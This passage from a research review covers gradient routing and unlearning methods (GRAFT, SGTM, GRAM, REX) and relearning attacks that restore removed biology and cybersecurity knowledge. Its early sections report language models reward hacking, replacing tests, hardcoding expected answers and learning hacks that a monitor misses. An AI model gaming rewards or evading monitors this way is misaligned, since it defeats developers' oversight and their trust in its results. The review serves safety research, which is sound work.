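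The GRAFT model solved 79% of puzzles in a version of the task where hacking was impossible, up from 60% for the starting model. In the comparison without routing, adding two adapters and deleting one was not enough to prevent hacking. Training on the anchor task alone didn't teach the model to hack, but it improved the puzzle score only slightly.

Of the alternatives, inoculation prompting came closest to GRAFT. In this method, the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable or required, then removes the instruction. Because the instruction already explains the hacking, training should change the model's general habits less. Inoculation prompting left more hacks than GRAFT in the main experiment. But when only half of the puzzles allowed hacking, it performed as well as GRAFT on both hacking and puzzle solving, without using a monitor during training.

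This experiment is strong evidence that GRAFT can avoid the harm done by a penalty, but weak evidence of absorption, because the model hardly used the undetected hacks while training with GRAFT. Replacing the test already earned full reward, so training put little pressure on the model to discover anything else. The retain adapter therefore had few unlabeled hacks to learn from, and the experiment doesn't show what it would have learned from many.

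### Six tasks where the model did find the blind spot

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million weights, on six toy tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" On color questions, it earned a bonus for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", and when the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model learned to use that word consistently. Other tasks rewarded flattery, repeating a phrase too often, or copying a list instead of sorting it.

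With both penalties and filtering, the detectable hacks mostly disappeared across the six tasks, but the model learned undetectable ones. GRAFT left less hacking than any other method the team tested, and its final model still did better than the starting model on the intended tasks. In some of these tasks, the model used undetected hacks throughout training, so the retain adapter received rewarded, unflagged hacks, but it learned little from them.

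Suitable anchor tasks were hard to find for such a small model. Instead, in one of every five attempts, the team ran the retain adapter alone on the same tasks and penalized the hacks that the monitor flagged. These results therefore reflect both routing and a penalty. Without any anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks. In the arithmetic experiment, leaving out the anchor made no significant difference.

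The team then made the monitor flag each detectable hack with a probability of only 50%, 25% or 10%. At every level, GRAFT left less hacking than a penalty did, and even at 10% it often left much less than ordinary training. But it was often worse than the penalty at teaching the intended task.

### Imitating a stronger model's attempts

In its largest experiment, the team trained Qwen3-32B, without reinforcement learning, to imitate records of stronger models working on programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and only a random fifth of those were labeled as hacks. Hacks made up 44% of the remaining, unlabeled data. Because the records were fixed in advance, the model was trained on these unlabeled hacks whether or not it would have discovered them itself.

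The researchers tested the finished models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling the model to hack. With the prompt, the GRAFT model hacked on none of the tasks, while a model trained without routing hacked on about 80%. The original model and a model trained on data with every hack removed both hacked on about 30%. The GRAFT model found as many correct solutions as the model trained on the hack-free data.

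Without the prompt, most methods hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the two-adapter model without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. So routing had a clear advantage only when the prompt told the model to hack. The team trained one model per method, and with 99 tasks the margin of error is wide. The missing labels were also random, which makes the test easier than one where the labels consistently miss one kind of hack.

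The frozen original model hacked on about 30% of tasks when told to, so deleting the forget adapter can't by itself explain a rate of zero. The retain adapter must have learned something that suppresses hacking. The forget adapter may have pushed the model toward hacking even on honest examples, and the retain adapter may have learned to counteract it. That counteracting effect would remain after the forget adapter was deleted. Ward and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They point out that a developer may not want a model that ignores an explicit instruction to hack.

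### Three reasons the retain adapter might learn less

How much the retain adapter learns from hacks that the monitor misses depends on three quantities:

learning ≈ number of missed hacks × size of the update from each × retain adapter's share of that update

Ward and colleagues propose a mechanism that would reduce each of them.

- **Less exploration:** a model that already earns a high reward from detected hacks has less reason to try undetected ones.
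- **Inoculation:** if what the forget adapter has learned already makes undetected hacks likely, the model has less left to learn from them.
- **Absorption:** if the forget adapter already has features for hacking, an undetected hack may strengthen those instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

Ward's team uses "absorption" more narrowly than Cloud and colleagues, who include the smaller errors that the team calls inoculation. In the two-weight model, the result of 0.17 comes entirely from inoculation, because every unlabeled example changes both weights equally.

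Less exploration probably explains much of the arithmetic result. It can't explain the 32-billion-weight experiment, where the examples were fixed, or the toy tasks in which the model kept using undetected hacks. The evidence for inoculation comes partly from comparing GRAFT with a related method, which trains a forget adapter on the labeled hacks, freezes it, and then trains the retain adapter on everything else. GRAFT did better, so a fixed forget adapter doesn't reproduce the whole effect. Absorption could explain the difference, but so could other advantages of training both adapters together.

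The team looked for absorption more directly in exploratory tests on the toy tasks. They did not see the strong separation between gradients in the two parts that Shilov and colleagues had reported. The settings were very different. SGTM trains a whole network from scratch on two languages, while GRAFT adds small adapters to a model that can already do most of what the task requires. The SGTM result was also less clear for the retain part than for the forget part. Together, the experiments are good evidence that confined models learn less from unlabeled bad examples, but not that this happens because the forget part receives most of each update.

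Another test supports the idea that the forget adapter can learn something general about hacking. After the arithmetic training, the researchers tested the model on LeetCode problems where it could see and edit the tests. The starting model hacked on 11.5% of them. With both adapters on, the trained model hacked on 40%, mostly by writing the expected answers into its code. It couldn't have practiced this method during training, because each arithmetic puzzle had just one case to solve. Deleting the forget adapter brought the rate down to 10%. But in four of five versions of the problems with less familiar instructions, hacking hardly rose above the starting model's rate even with the forget adapter on.

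### When GRAFT fails

GRAFT relies on the detected and undetected hacks having something in common. In a toy task about adding numbers, the monitor caught answers containing "indeed" and missed those containing the other three bonus words. When the researchers reversed which words it caught and missed, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. The same kind of reversal did little harm in two other tasks, where the researchers note that the monitor still caught a substantial share of the hacks. A developer can't easily check whether the hacks have enough in common, because the monitor doesn't count the ones it misses.

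GRAFT can also leave the model with no good answers to learn from. In a harder version of the list-sorting task, the model couldn't tell which prompts rewarded copying, so it copied the list every time and never produced a sorted one for reinforcement learning to reward. A penalty did slightly better because it lowered the reward for copying. Ward and colleagues suggest combining GRAFT with a penalty when a developer has several monitors, using some to set the reward and others to select which adapter to update.

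They also chose tasks and monitors where they knew a penalty would teach undetected hacking, and they don't estimate how often this happens in practice. Their monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple fixed rules. A developer would more likely use another language model as a monitor, and its mistakes may be harder to describe and may change as the trained model's answers change.

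### Routing without any labels

In July 2026, a researcher with a single graphics card tried to detect cheating without a monitor. The researcher collected about 20 pairs of honest and cheating solutions to programming problems and averaged the difference between their representations inside a 4-billion-weight model. The resulting direction was supposed to identify cheating solutions during training, so that their gradients could go to a forget adapter.

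In an early version, the researcher saved time by inserting hacks written by another model into the training data. The monitor seemed to work perfectly, but so did a direction based on the difference between vampires and werewolves, because almost any meaningful direction could separate the two models' writing. Once all the attempts came from the model in training, none of the directions obtained without labels was precise enough to serve as a monitor.

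The researcher then dropped the masks and used the direction only to choose the adapters' starting weights, giving one adapter a head start on hacking and the other on honest solutions. Every attempt updated both adapters. The trained model hacked 52.9% of the time, and deleting the adapter meant for hacking reduced this to 19.5%. But when the researcher swapped the two starting directions as a control, the model left after the deletion hacked only slightly more, about 22% of the time. Most of the reduction may therefore come from deleting half of what the model had learned, whichever half it was. The remaining model solved about 17% of the problems honestly, compared with 15% in the control. The tests used only 32 prompts.

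## Does a deleted behavior return under later fine-tuning?

A network that could learn a subject once can learn it again, so a deleted behavior always returns with enough data. Researchers can still measure whether it returns faster than it would develop in a model that never had it. After perfect deletion, as in the two-weight model, relearning should take as long as learning did. If a real model needs only a tenth of the text that a never-taught model needs, something in its weights must be helping it relearn, most likely the knowledge the developer tried to remove.

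### What relearning speed can show

Fast relearning is good evidence that knowledge survived. Slow relearning is weak evidence that it is gone, because other things can slow relearning. SpecDef, the defense that raises the curvature of the loss, makes relearning very hard but barely changes the model's benchmark scores, so the knowledge is still there. A model that has lost general ability may also be slow to learn any subject.

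The number of fine-tuning steps a model needs to recover a deleted skill means little unless it is compared with the number needed by a model that was never taught the skill. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make this objection to earlier tests. If a model recovers a skill after 200 steps, the skill may have been hidden, or 200 steps may be enough to teach it from nothing.

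A score can also rise because fine-tuning repairs a broken model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that unlearning with gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set worse, ruined Zephyr-7B as a whole and left its general accuracy at 26.3%. The relearning attack raised accuracy on the removed subject by 16.5 points, but it also raised general accuracy to 54.5%, so much of the gain on the removed subject may not have been recovered knowledge.

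### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the training data and the trained weights would have been different. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if nobody could tell from the resulting weights which year was the true one. Formally, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

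Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so they estimate it with the kind of relearning test described earlier, which fine-tunes on most of the removed facts and tests on the rest. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, fine-tuned the unlearned model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. Such fine-tuning can undo a general habit of withholding answers. The result is a recovery rate:

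recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy of the original model after the same attack

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. One was RMU, another raised the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and the third trained the model on wrong answers. The facts came from pre-training and included the years of major 20th-century events and facts from a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on those subjects to 25%, the attack recovered most of the event dates.

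The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 70% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 61.6%. The attack would then have recovered 81% of the original's margin over chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

The results differed for one group of facts, random birthdays for invented names, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning, the recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. Accuracy with those two methods was therefore also below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model reached after the same attack when it had never seen the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pre-training does, which makes them easier to remove. They used only one such dataset, but the result is a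 reason to distrust tests that teach a model invented facts and then make it unlearn them.

They also used the birthdays to check that their attack can find hidden knowledge. They trained only the first half of the layers on the birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy, then unlearned some of the birthdays by updating only the second half. The first half hadn't changed, so it must still have held the information. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%. This is also a warning about unlearning methods that update only a few layers, such as RMU, since knowledge in the other layers stays in place.

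A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts are gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, exposing some wouldn't expose the others. The attack also doesn't work for skills such as coding, because practicing one part of a skill helps with the rest.

### Later tests of unlearning

Newer methods do somewhat better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied the same attack to event dates and to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. It is hard to compare how far accuracy rebounds when methods start from different scores, so the paper also compared versions of two methods that had almost the same accuracy before the attack. Adding its own technique, MCU, consistently lowered accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack.

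*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes the never-taught baseline, a model trained only on the retain set. The attack fine-tuned each unlearned model on a random tenth of its forget set, and the test measured how much of an answer the model needed before it could complete the rest. One method, NPO combined with a different optimizer, stayed close to the never-taught model throughout. NPO trains a model to make the forget text less likely, and the optimizer adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling every weight separately, as Adam does. The result is encouraging for ordinary unlearning, but the attack used only 1% of the full dataset.

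Other results from 2026 are less favorable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that, in three models, the methods that looked best before the attack tended to lose the most after it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back forgotten text even when the data contains none of that text. Its title calls syntax the "hidden driver".

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through methods related to RMU. A few examples from the forget set, or from closely related text, fully restored what the models had forgotten, while unrelated examples did not. Attacks using biology text also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology text teaches little about cybersecurity, so that knowledge must have still been in the weights. Unlearning had probably suppressed both subjects in a similar way, so reversing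 the suppression of one also reversed it for the other.

### Matching outputs does not match weights

An unlearning method could fail because it doesn't imitate a never-taught model closely enough. Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) tested the best possible case by training a model to copy the predictions of one that had never seen the forget set.

They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second one on the English alone. They then distilled the English-only model into the bilingual one, which means they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities. They continued until the two models' predictions on both languages were almost identical. As a comparison, they distilled the English-only model into a new network with random starting weights.

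All three models now behaved the same way, but the formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly, while the new network was about as slow as the English-only model. The pattern was the same at every learning rate, and in a second experiment that removed multiplication and division. In the version of the two-weight model that multiplies its weights, settings with almost equal outputs also learned at very different speeds.

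The result implies that a network can keep a skill in its weights without the skill affecting its predictions. Training a fresh network to copy those predictions doesn't transfer the skill, because the new network never receives the old weights. A developer can use this method without having a model that was never taught the skill. Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean or multiplication with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialized network. The unlearning step used labeled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pre-training data. The new networks relearned the skills much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

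A network distilled from an unlearned model learns whatever skill that model still displays. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left its model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, left 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Distillation gave less protection after RMU than after MaxEnt.

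Training a new network also costs far more than unlearning. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of a random one:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, UNDO shrinks every weight in a copy of the model to 40% of its value and adds noise at 6% of the strength used to initialize a new network. Distillation then repairs the copy. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% as much computation.

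UNDO damages every weight because the developer doesn't know which ones hold the skill, so it takes a lot of compute on a large model. On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues only had enough compute to distill on text equal to 0.015% of the original pre-training data. UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. If training has confined the skill to a known part of the network, the developer can destroy that part and leave the rest alone.

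### How much text the Wikipedia model needs

Shilov and colleagues tested this on the SGTM model that had learned biology from Wikipedia. After deleting the forget part, they fine-tuned all the remaining weights on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps until the model's biology loss matched that of a model trained normally on every article. They ran the same attack on a model unlearned with RMU and on two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter had removed only biology articles, and the strict filter had also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environment.

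| How the team removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM, forget part deleted | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The RMU model recovered after fine-tuning on less than a tenth of that amount, while the SGTM model needed two thirds of it. By this measure, deleting the forget part worked about as well as never training on the subject.

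The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general text than the filtered models, so it might have been slower to learn anything. In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, saved when their general loss was slightly higher than SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered model, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps. Being worse at general text may explain SGTM's small lead over weak filtering, but it can't plausibly explain a sevenfold difference from RMU.

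SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at the start of this test, before the two curves met. The researchers conclude that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially. They measured only prediction loss, so the test can't show whether the easily recovered part included useful facts or was mostly vocabulary and style.

### A small attack on GRAM

Roland and colleagues ran a much smaller attack on GRAM, the method with a removable module for each subject. For each removed subject, they fine-tuned the 800-million-weight model on 512 passages, which contained about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the original training text on that subject. They allowed up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the version with the lowest loss on new text.

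GRAM and LoRA adapters that the team trained separately and then removed both resisted the attack about as well as filtering did. The attack reversed most of the effect of MaxEnt, which the team applied to a normally trained model for comparison. An earlier experiment on children's stories used an even smaller attack, with about 33,000 tokens per topic. The table gives the compute ratios for the removed topics, where lower is better.

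| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, modules deleted | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters, removed | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The low figures for LoRA partly reflect a weaker model. Its compute ratio on ordinary stories was 0.84, compared with 0.94 for GRAM.

Roland and colleagues write that their half-million-token budget "models a limited adversary", and that with much more data or computation even a filtered model should partly recover. As a rough comparison, even the RMU model in the Wikipedia experiment needed 26 times as many tokens to recover fully, though the models and measures differ. The GRAM results therefore show that, unlike with MaxEnt, a small sample doesn't unlock hidden knowledge, but they don't show how much text a determined attacker would need.

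They also didn't test what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions, which could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

### REX after ordinary fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues tested this with REX, their method of moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts. They fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, after removing the life-science portions. The experiment measures how much of the hazardous knowledge returns by accident during the kind of training that most models undergo before release.

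On Qwen3.5, the WMDP biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8% with REX, and from 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU. Because the two started at different levels, Jin and colleagues calculate how much of the original removal was left:

share kept = (original score − score after fine-tuning) / (original score − score before fine-tuning)

The original model scored 83.2%. After fine-tuning, REX therefore kept 40.4 of the 50.8 points by which it had lowered the score, or about 80%, and RMU kept 4.9 of 39.1, or about 13%. This share doesn't measure how much a method lowered the score in the first place, so a weak method can have a high share. NPO had lowered the score only to 76.4%, and fine-tuning left it at 76.0%, for a share of more than 100%.

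REX kept 83% of the removal on Gemma 4 but only 53% on Intern-S2, where the score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. That is well above chance, though RMU's score on the same model ended much higher, at 82.0%. For cybersecurity, REX's score on Qwen3.5 hardly changed, from 28.2% to 27.3%, while RMU's rose from 27.5% to 40.6%.

### Fine-tuning without the removed experts

These REX results depend on putting the deleted experts back before the fine-tuning and deleting them again afterwards, as Jin and colleagues did. Only the developer can do this, because a person who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts.

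In an experiment from the paper that more closely matches that person's situation, the team fine-tuned the model on the same data without putting the experts back. The table gives WMDP biology scores before and after training on the 250 million tokens.

| Model during fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1%, then 78.3% | 37.4%, then 82.0% | 29.2%, then 60.8% |
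| REX, experts absent | 32.4%, then 63.0% | 29.6%, then 64.6% | 33.6%, then 55.7% |
| REX, experts put back and deleted again | 32.4%, then 42.8% | 29.6%, then 55.0% | 33.6%, then 41.3% |

Without the experts, REX kept 40% of the removal on Qwen3.5, 35% on Intern-S2 and 51% on Gemma 4. It still did better than RMU, but its 40% on Qwen3.5 was half of the 80% that the developer's procedure kept.

The scores also suggest that, in Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary fine-tuning undid the RMU step almost exactly but left the effect of deleting the experts in place. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after the deletion, 32.4% after RMU, and 63.0% after fine-tuning. Intern-S2 scored 64.3%, 29.6%, and 64.6% at the same stages. Gemma 4 fits this pattern less well, since it scored 70.2% after the deletion but only 55.7% after fine-tuning.

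Restoring the experts apparently protects the RMU step as well. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends text related to the hazardous subject to the restored experts, so most of what the model learns from that text goes into weights that the developer will delete. This resembles absorption in the models trained from scratch. REX is therefore useful to a company that does all the fine-tuning itself, including one that fine-tunes for customers without giving them the weights.

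Every fine-tuning run in the paper used the same instruction data, with the life-science portions removed, so none of them tests what an attacker could do by training the public model on biology papers. If 250 million tokens without deliberate biology content can bring Qwen3.5 back to 63%, hazardous text would probably take it at least that far with fewer tokens. Jin and colleagues also had no comparison model that had never been taught the removed knowledge, because making one would mean repeating the pre-training of a 35-billion-weight model on filtered data. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the recovery came from knowledge left in the weights and how much any capable model would have gained from the same training.

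## What is lost with the deleted part, and does the method scale?

Permanently deleting a behavior can make a model worse, because useful abilities may have depended on the same weights. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities entangled. For example, much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the ability to build one may unavoidably damage the model's knowledge of biology. The researchers suggest that gradient routing may offer a better trade-off than filtering, because a developer could confine a narrower set of abilities than a filter would have to remove, but they don't claim it avoids the trade-off.

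### The cost of keeping text out of the core

One of GRAM's settings controls how often text on a removable subject also updates the core, the part that every user gets. To measure the trade-off, Roland and colleagues varied this setting in their small model of children's stories and recorded compute ratios, where 1 matches an ordinary model.

| Share of a topic's batches that update the core | Ordinary stories | Topic with its module on | Topic with its module off |
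|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

All three scores rose together. Learning from stories about alien encounters and deadlines made the core better at ordinary stories, so keeping those stories out left it worse at ordinary ones, even though the topics have little to do with the rest. Blocks on internal representations can have a similar drawback. Nadaf's projection prevented broad misalignment, but the model lost the narrow task too.

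### Medicine, chemistry and the environment

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured loss separately on articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment and on articles about culture, geography and history. They converted each loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. The table shows the difference between that amount and the compute used in an ordinary model's full training.

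| How the team removed biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|
| SGTM, forget part deleted | 38% less | 5% less |
| Weak filter (biology articles) | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter (related subjects too) | 67% less | 15% more |

SGTM damaged the model's knowledge of the related subjects much more than the weak filter did, even though the SGTM model trained on all the articles in those subjects. The developer may want some of that damage, since these articles contain biology that the weak filter let through. The scores don't show whether the model forgot facts about viruses or about heart surgery.

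REX, which moves knowledge into removable experts, had a similar effect on much larger models. Jin and colleagues separated ten biology and health subjects in the MMLU exam from the rest, and compared the original models with versions that had undergone both deletion and RMU cleanup.

| Model | Biology and health subjects | All other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9%, then 66.9% | 81.7%, then 79.0% |
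| Intern-S2 | 88.7%, then 68.2% | 84.4%, then 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 81.5%, then 59.8% | 73.1%, then 70.3% |

The ten subjects make up 15% of the questions but account for 57–75% of the drop in the overall score. A medical student or a nurse asking about these subjects therefore faces a loss of 20 points or more, even though the overall score falls by only 4 to 6 points.

It is less clear whether thorough removal has to do this much damage. On Intern-S2, applying the same RMU cleanup to the original model lowered the hazardous-biology score almost as far as REX did (33.3% against 29.6%) but left the score on the ten subjects at 85.8%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions. The quick return of those answers under fine-tuning supports their interpretation, but until someone fine-tunes the model, RMU is better for a user with ordinary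 medical questions. On Gemma 4, a separately tuned version of RMU lowered the score on the ten subjects as much as REX did.

Ordinary fine-tuning restored some of the lost biology knowledge. Intern-S2's score on the ten subjects rose to 76.8%, but its hazardous-biology score also rose, to 55.0%, in the same run.

The damage can also reach subjects that seem unrelated. When Jin and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4, taking out the new experts lowered the model's scores on cybersecurity and grade-school math problems by 9.5 points each. Fine-tuning later restored most of the lost math performance. This was by far the worst case. Across 48 comparisons of general ability with and without the experts, the median change was 0.6 points.

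With Cloud and colleagues' earlier method, Expand, Route, Ablate, the damage to the model's performance on ordinary stories grew in proportion to the amount of text they routed. In their 700-million-weight model, deletion raised the loss on both biology and web text by well over 1. After repair on web text and a short retraining on two biology documents, the increases fell to 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on biology. Most of the general damage was therefore easy to repair, but most of the intended damage to the model's performance on biology was also easy to reverse.

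Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the research company AE Studio, reports that deleting one of its modules did not reduce general performance. But the score for general performance combines results on web text, code and scientific papers, so a loss in medicine alone could easily go unnoticed.

### Subjects with documents and skills without them

All of these experiments remove knowledge of a subject covered in its own documents, such as virology papers, which a classifier can label. The harmful part of the subject also depends on particular facts that most other documents don't contain. Roland and colleagues examined three sample sentences word by word and found that deleting a module mainly hurt the prediction of technical terms such as "latency" and "fission" and barely affected grammar and common words.

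Planning and persuasion are harder to confine to the deleted weights. Advertisements, court opinions, novels and letters to a landlord all contain persuasion, so a developer who labeled every example would label a large part of the training data. Labeling only the obvious cases, such as propaganda, wouldn't help much either. SGTM and GRAM train the retained weights to predict ordinary text by themselves, and understanding how people persuade one another improves those predictions. The retained weights would therefore still learn the skill.

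Absorption is unlikely to fix this, because it needs the forget part to be active, and both methods switch that part off for much or all of the text labeled as ordinary. No one has tried to confine a skill this general. Cloud and colleagues note that a wide range of training objectives may reinforce the same ability, which makes that ability hard to separate from everything else.

### The price in training

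To calculate the cost of SGTM, Shilov and colleagues trained four ordinary models with 34 to 254 million weights and fitted a curve to their losses:

loss = α × C^(−β)

C is the training compute, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each group of subjects. Inverting the curve gives the amount of compute that corresponds to any loss. By this measure, the SGTM model's general knowledge was as good as that of an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute.

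The paper reports SGTM's slowdown in training on general knowledge as 5% in its results and 6% in its introduction. Both figures come from the same chart, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It may be due to rounding, since a model that wastes 5.4% of its compute needs 5.7% more to catch up (1/0.946 ≈ 1.057), and these round to 5% and 6%. Neither figure includes any extra time that the masks add to each training step, because the calculation uses only the final losses.

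The choice of baseline for SGTM matters more than the choice between 5% and 6%. A developer worried about biology would otherwise use a filter, and the filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because they spent the same compute on more general articles. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM's result is worth about 14% less compute (0.95/1.10). These numbers are rough, because the weak filter replaced only 3.7% of the text, and that many extra articles can't easily explain its 10% gain.

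In the Spanish experiments, SGTM's disadvantage on English was largest when the labels were accurate, which is also when a filter would work well. The disadvantage shrank as the team added errors to the labels.

GRAM saves compute when a developer wants several versions of a model. Roland and colleagues compared it with five filtered models, one trained on general text alone and four that each added one subject. GRAM replaces those five training runs with one, so it uses a fifth of the compute. To keep the comparison fair, they trained GRAM on slightly less text, which offset the extra computation in its modules. LoRA adapters on a model trained only on general text offer the same saving, so this saving is more a reason to avoid repeated filtering than a reason to choose gradient routing.

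GRAM also needs more memory. In a model with 800 million weights, each module adds 49 million, so four modules make the stored model about a quarter larger. Twenty modules of that size would contain more weights than the original model. In the small story model, increasing the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 changed quality little, though the model became somewhat better at predicting the deleted topics.

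### One model for several kinds of user

The claimed benefit in return is access control. For example, a hospital laboratory could use the model with its virology module on, while the public uses the same model with the module off. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a model a subject after pre-training may work less well than including it in pre-training, which would be a reason to build in the module from the start rather than add virology later for the laboratory.

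The model has to work both with the core alone and with a module active. When Roland and colleagues never switched a module on for ordinary stories during training, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module active, because the modules had never been trained not to interfere with the core. When they always switched one on, the core came to depend on it and scored only 0.79 alone. Intermediate settings gave about 0.93 in both conditions.

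A module can also be turned partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number increased, the model's virology performance rose steadily from its level with the module deleted to nearly that of an ordinary model, while general performance stayed the same. LoRA adapters allow the same adjustment.

LoRA adapters interfere with one another when several are on at once, while GRAM's modules don't. This may be because the adapters duplicate some of what they learn. For example, the virology and nuclear physics adapters might each learn to make formal scientific prose more likely, so with both on, the model would make that adjustment twice. In GRAM, the core can learn such shared features itself, because some of each subject's text updates it.

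Roland and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the difference. The module's shape is probably not the cause, since GRAM worked about equally well with LoRA adapters. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes the evidence on new combinations as preliminary.

REX also produces two versions of one model, and the version for trusted users loses a little hazardous knowledge too. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on that knowledge than the original model. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a developer could also monitor a confined part instead of deleting it. If the virology module becomes very active during a conversation, the developer could check whether that user has permission.

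### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM, LoRA and filtered models at seven sizes between 50 million and 5 billion weights, increasing the general training text from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. In every model, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects.

GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every model size, and both methods became more effective as the models grew. The researchers suggest that a small model improves at nuclear physics mostly by learning ordinary English, which a filtered model also learns, while more of a large model's improvement comes from learning physics itself, which a filtered model isn't trained on. A lower compute ratio therefore means that the larger filtered model has fallen further behind an ordinary model of its own size, not that it knows less physics than the smaller filtered model.

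Resistance to fine-tuning also rose with model size, partly because the attack always used about half a million tokens per removed subject. That was around 22% of the subject's original training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest.

The results for the two largest sizes are less certain than the rest. The team trained three models per method at each size up to 800 million weights, but only one at 2 billion and one at 5 billion. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model was also unexpectedly good at virology, the subject it was meant to keep, and the researchers traced this to a change in procedure.

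Large training runs add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. In the GRAM runs on models with fewer than 5 billion weights, all the small batches in one update had to follow the same masking rule, which weakened what the modules learned. The team compensated by showing the model each subject three or four times as often. In the 5-billion-weight model, each small batch could follow its own rule, but the team kept the extra repetition, so the model learned more virology than intended.

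They checked this explanation at 200 million weights, without the extra repetition. Changing the procedure raised the score on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on removed subjects (0.70 and 0.69), so the removal result at 5 billion weights is probably sound. For virology, the team's chart shows a guess at what the model would have scored with better settings, and that guess is not evidence about scaling.

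SGTM's leakage also fell with size, though only between 8 and 64 million weights.

### Untested conditions

The largest GRAM model has five billion weights, about a twenty-fourth as many as gpt-oss, the open model OpenAI released in 2025. It also trained on less than a fifth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. REX works on models with up to 35 billion weights, but it starts after pre-training, so we can't tell from it whether confinement during pre-training would also work at that size.

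After pre-training, developers train a model to follow instructions and then reward it for completing tasks. Nobody has put a model whose weight updates were confined during pre-training through these stages. The nearest evidence is the instruction training in the REX experiments, which gave encouraging results when the removable experts were present. Reinforcement learning could pose a greater risk to the separation, because it rewards any route to a correct answer, including one that rebuilds a missing skill in the core.

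The pre-training studies also measure success almost entirely by prediction loss. Loss is a good general guide to ability, but a model that predicts virology papers badly might still help someone fix a failed experiment. A convincing test would give people realistic tasks, such as planning laboratory work or finding a software flaw, and compare how much help they get from the model with the module on, the model with the module off, and a filtered model.

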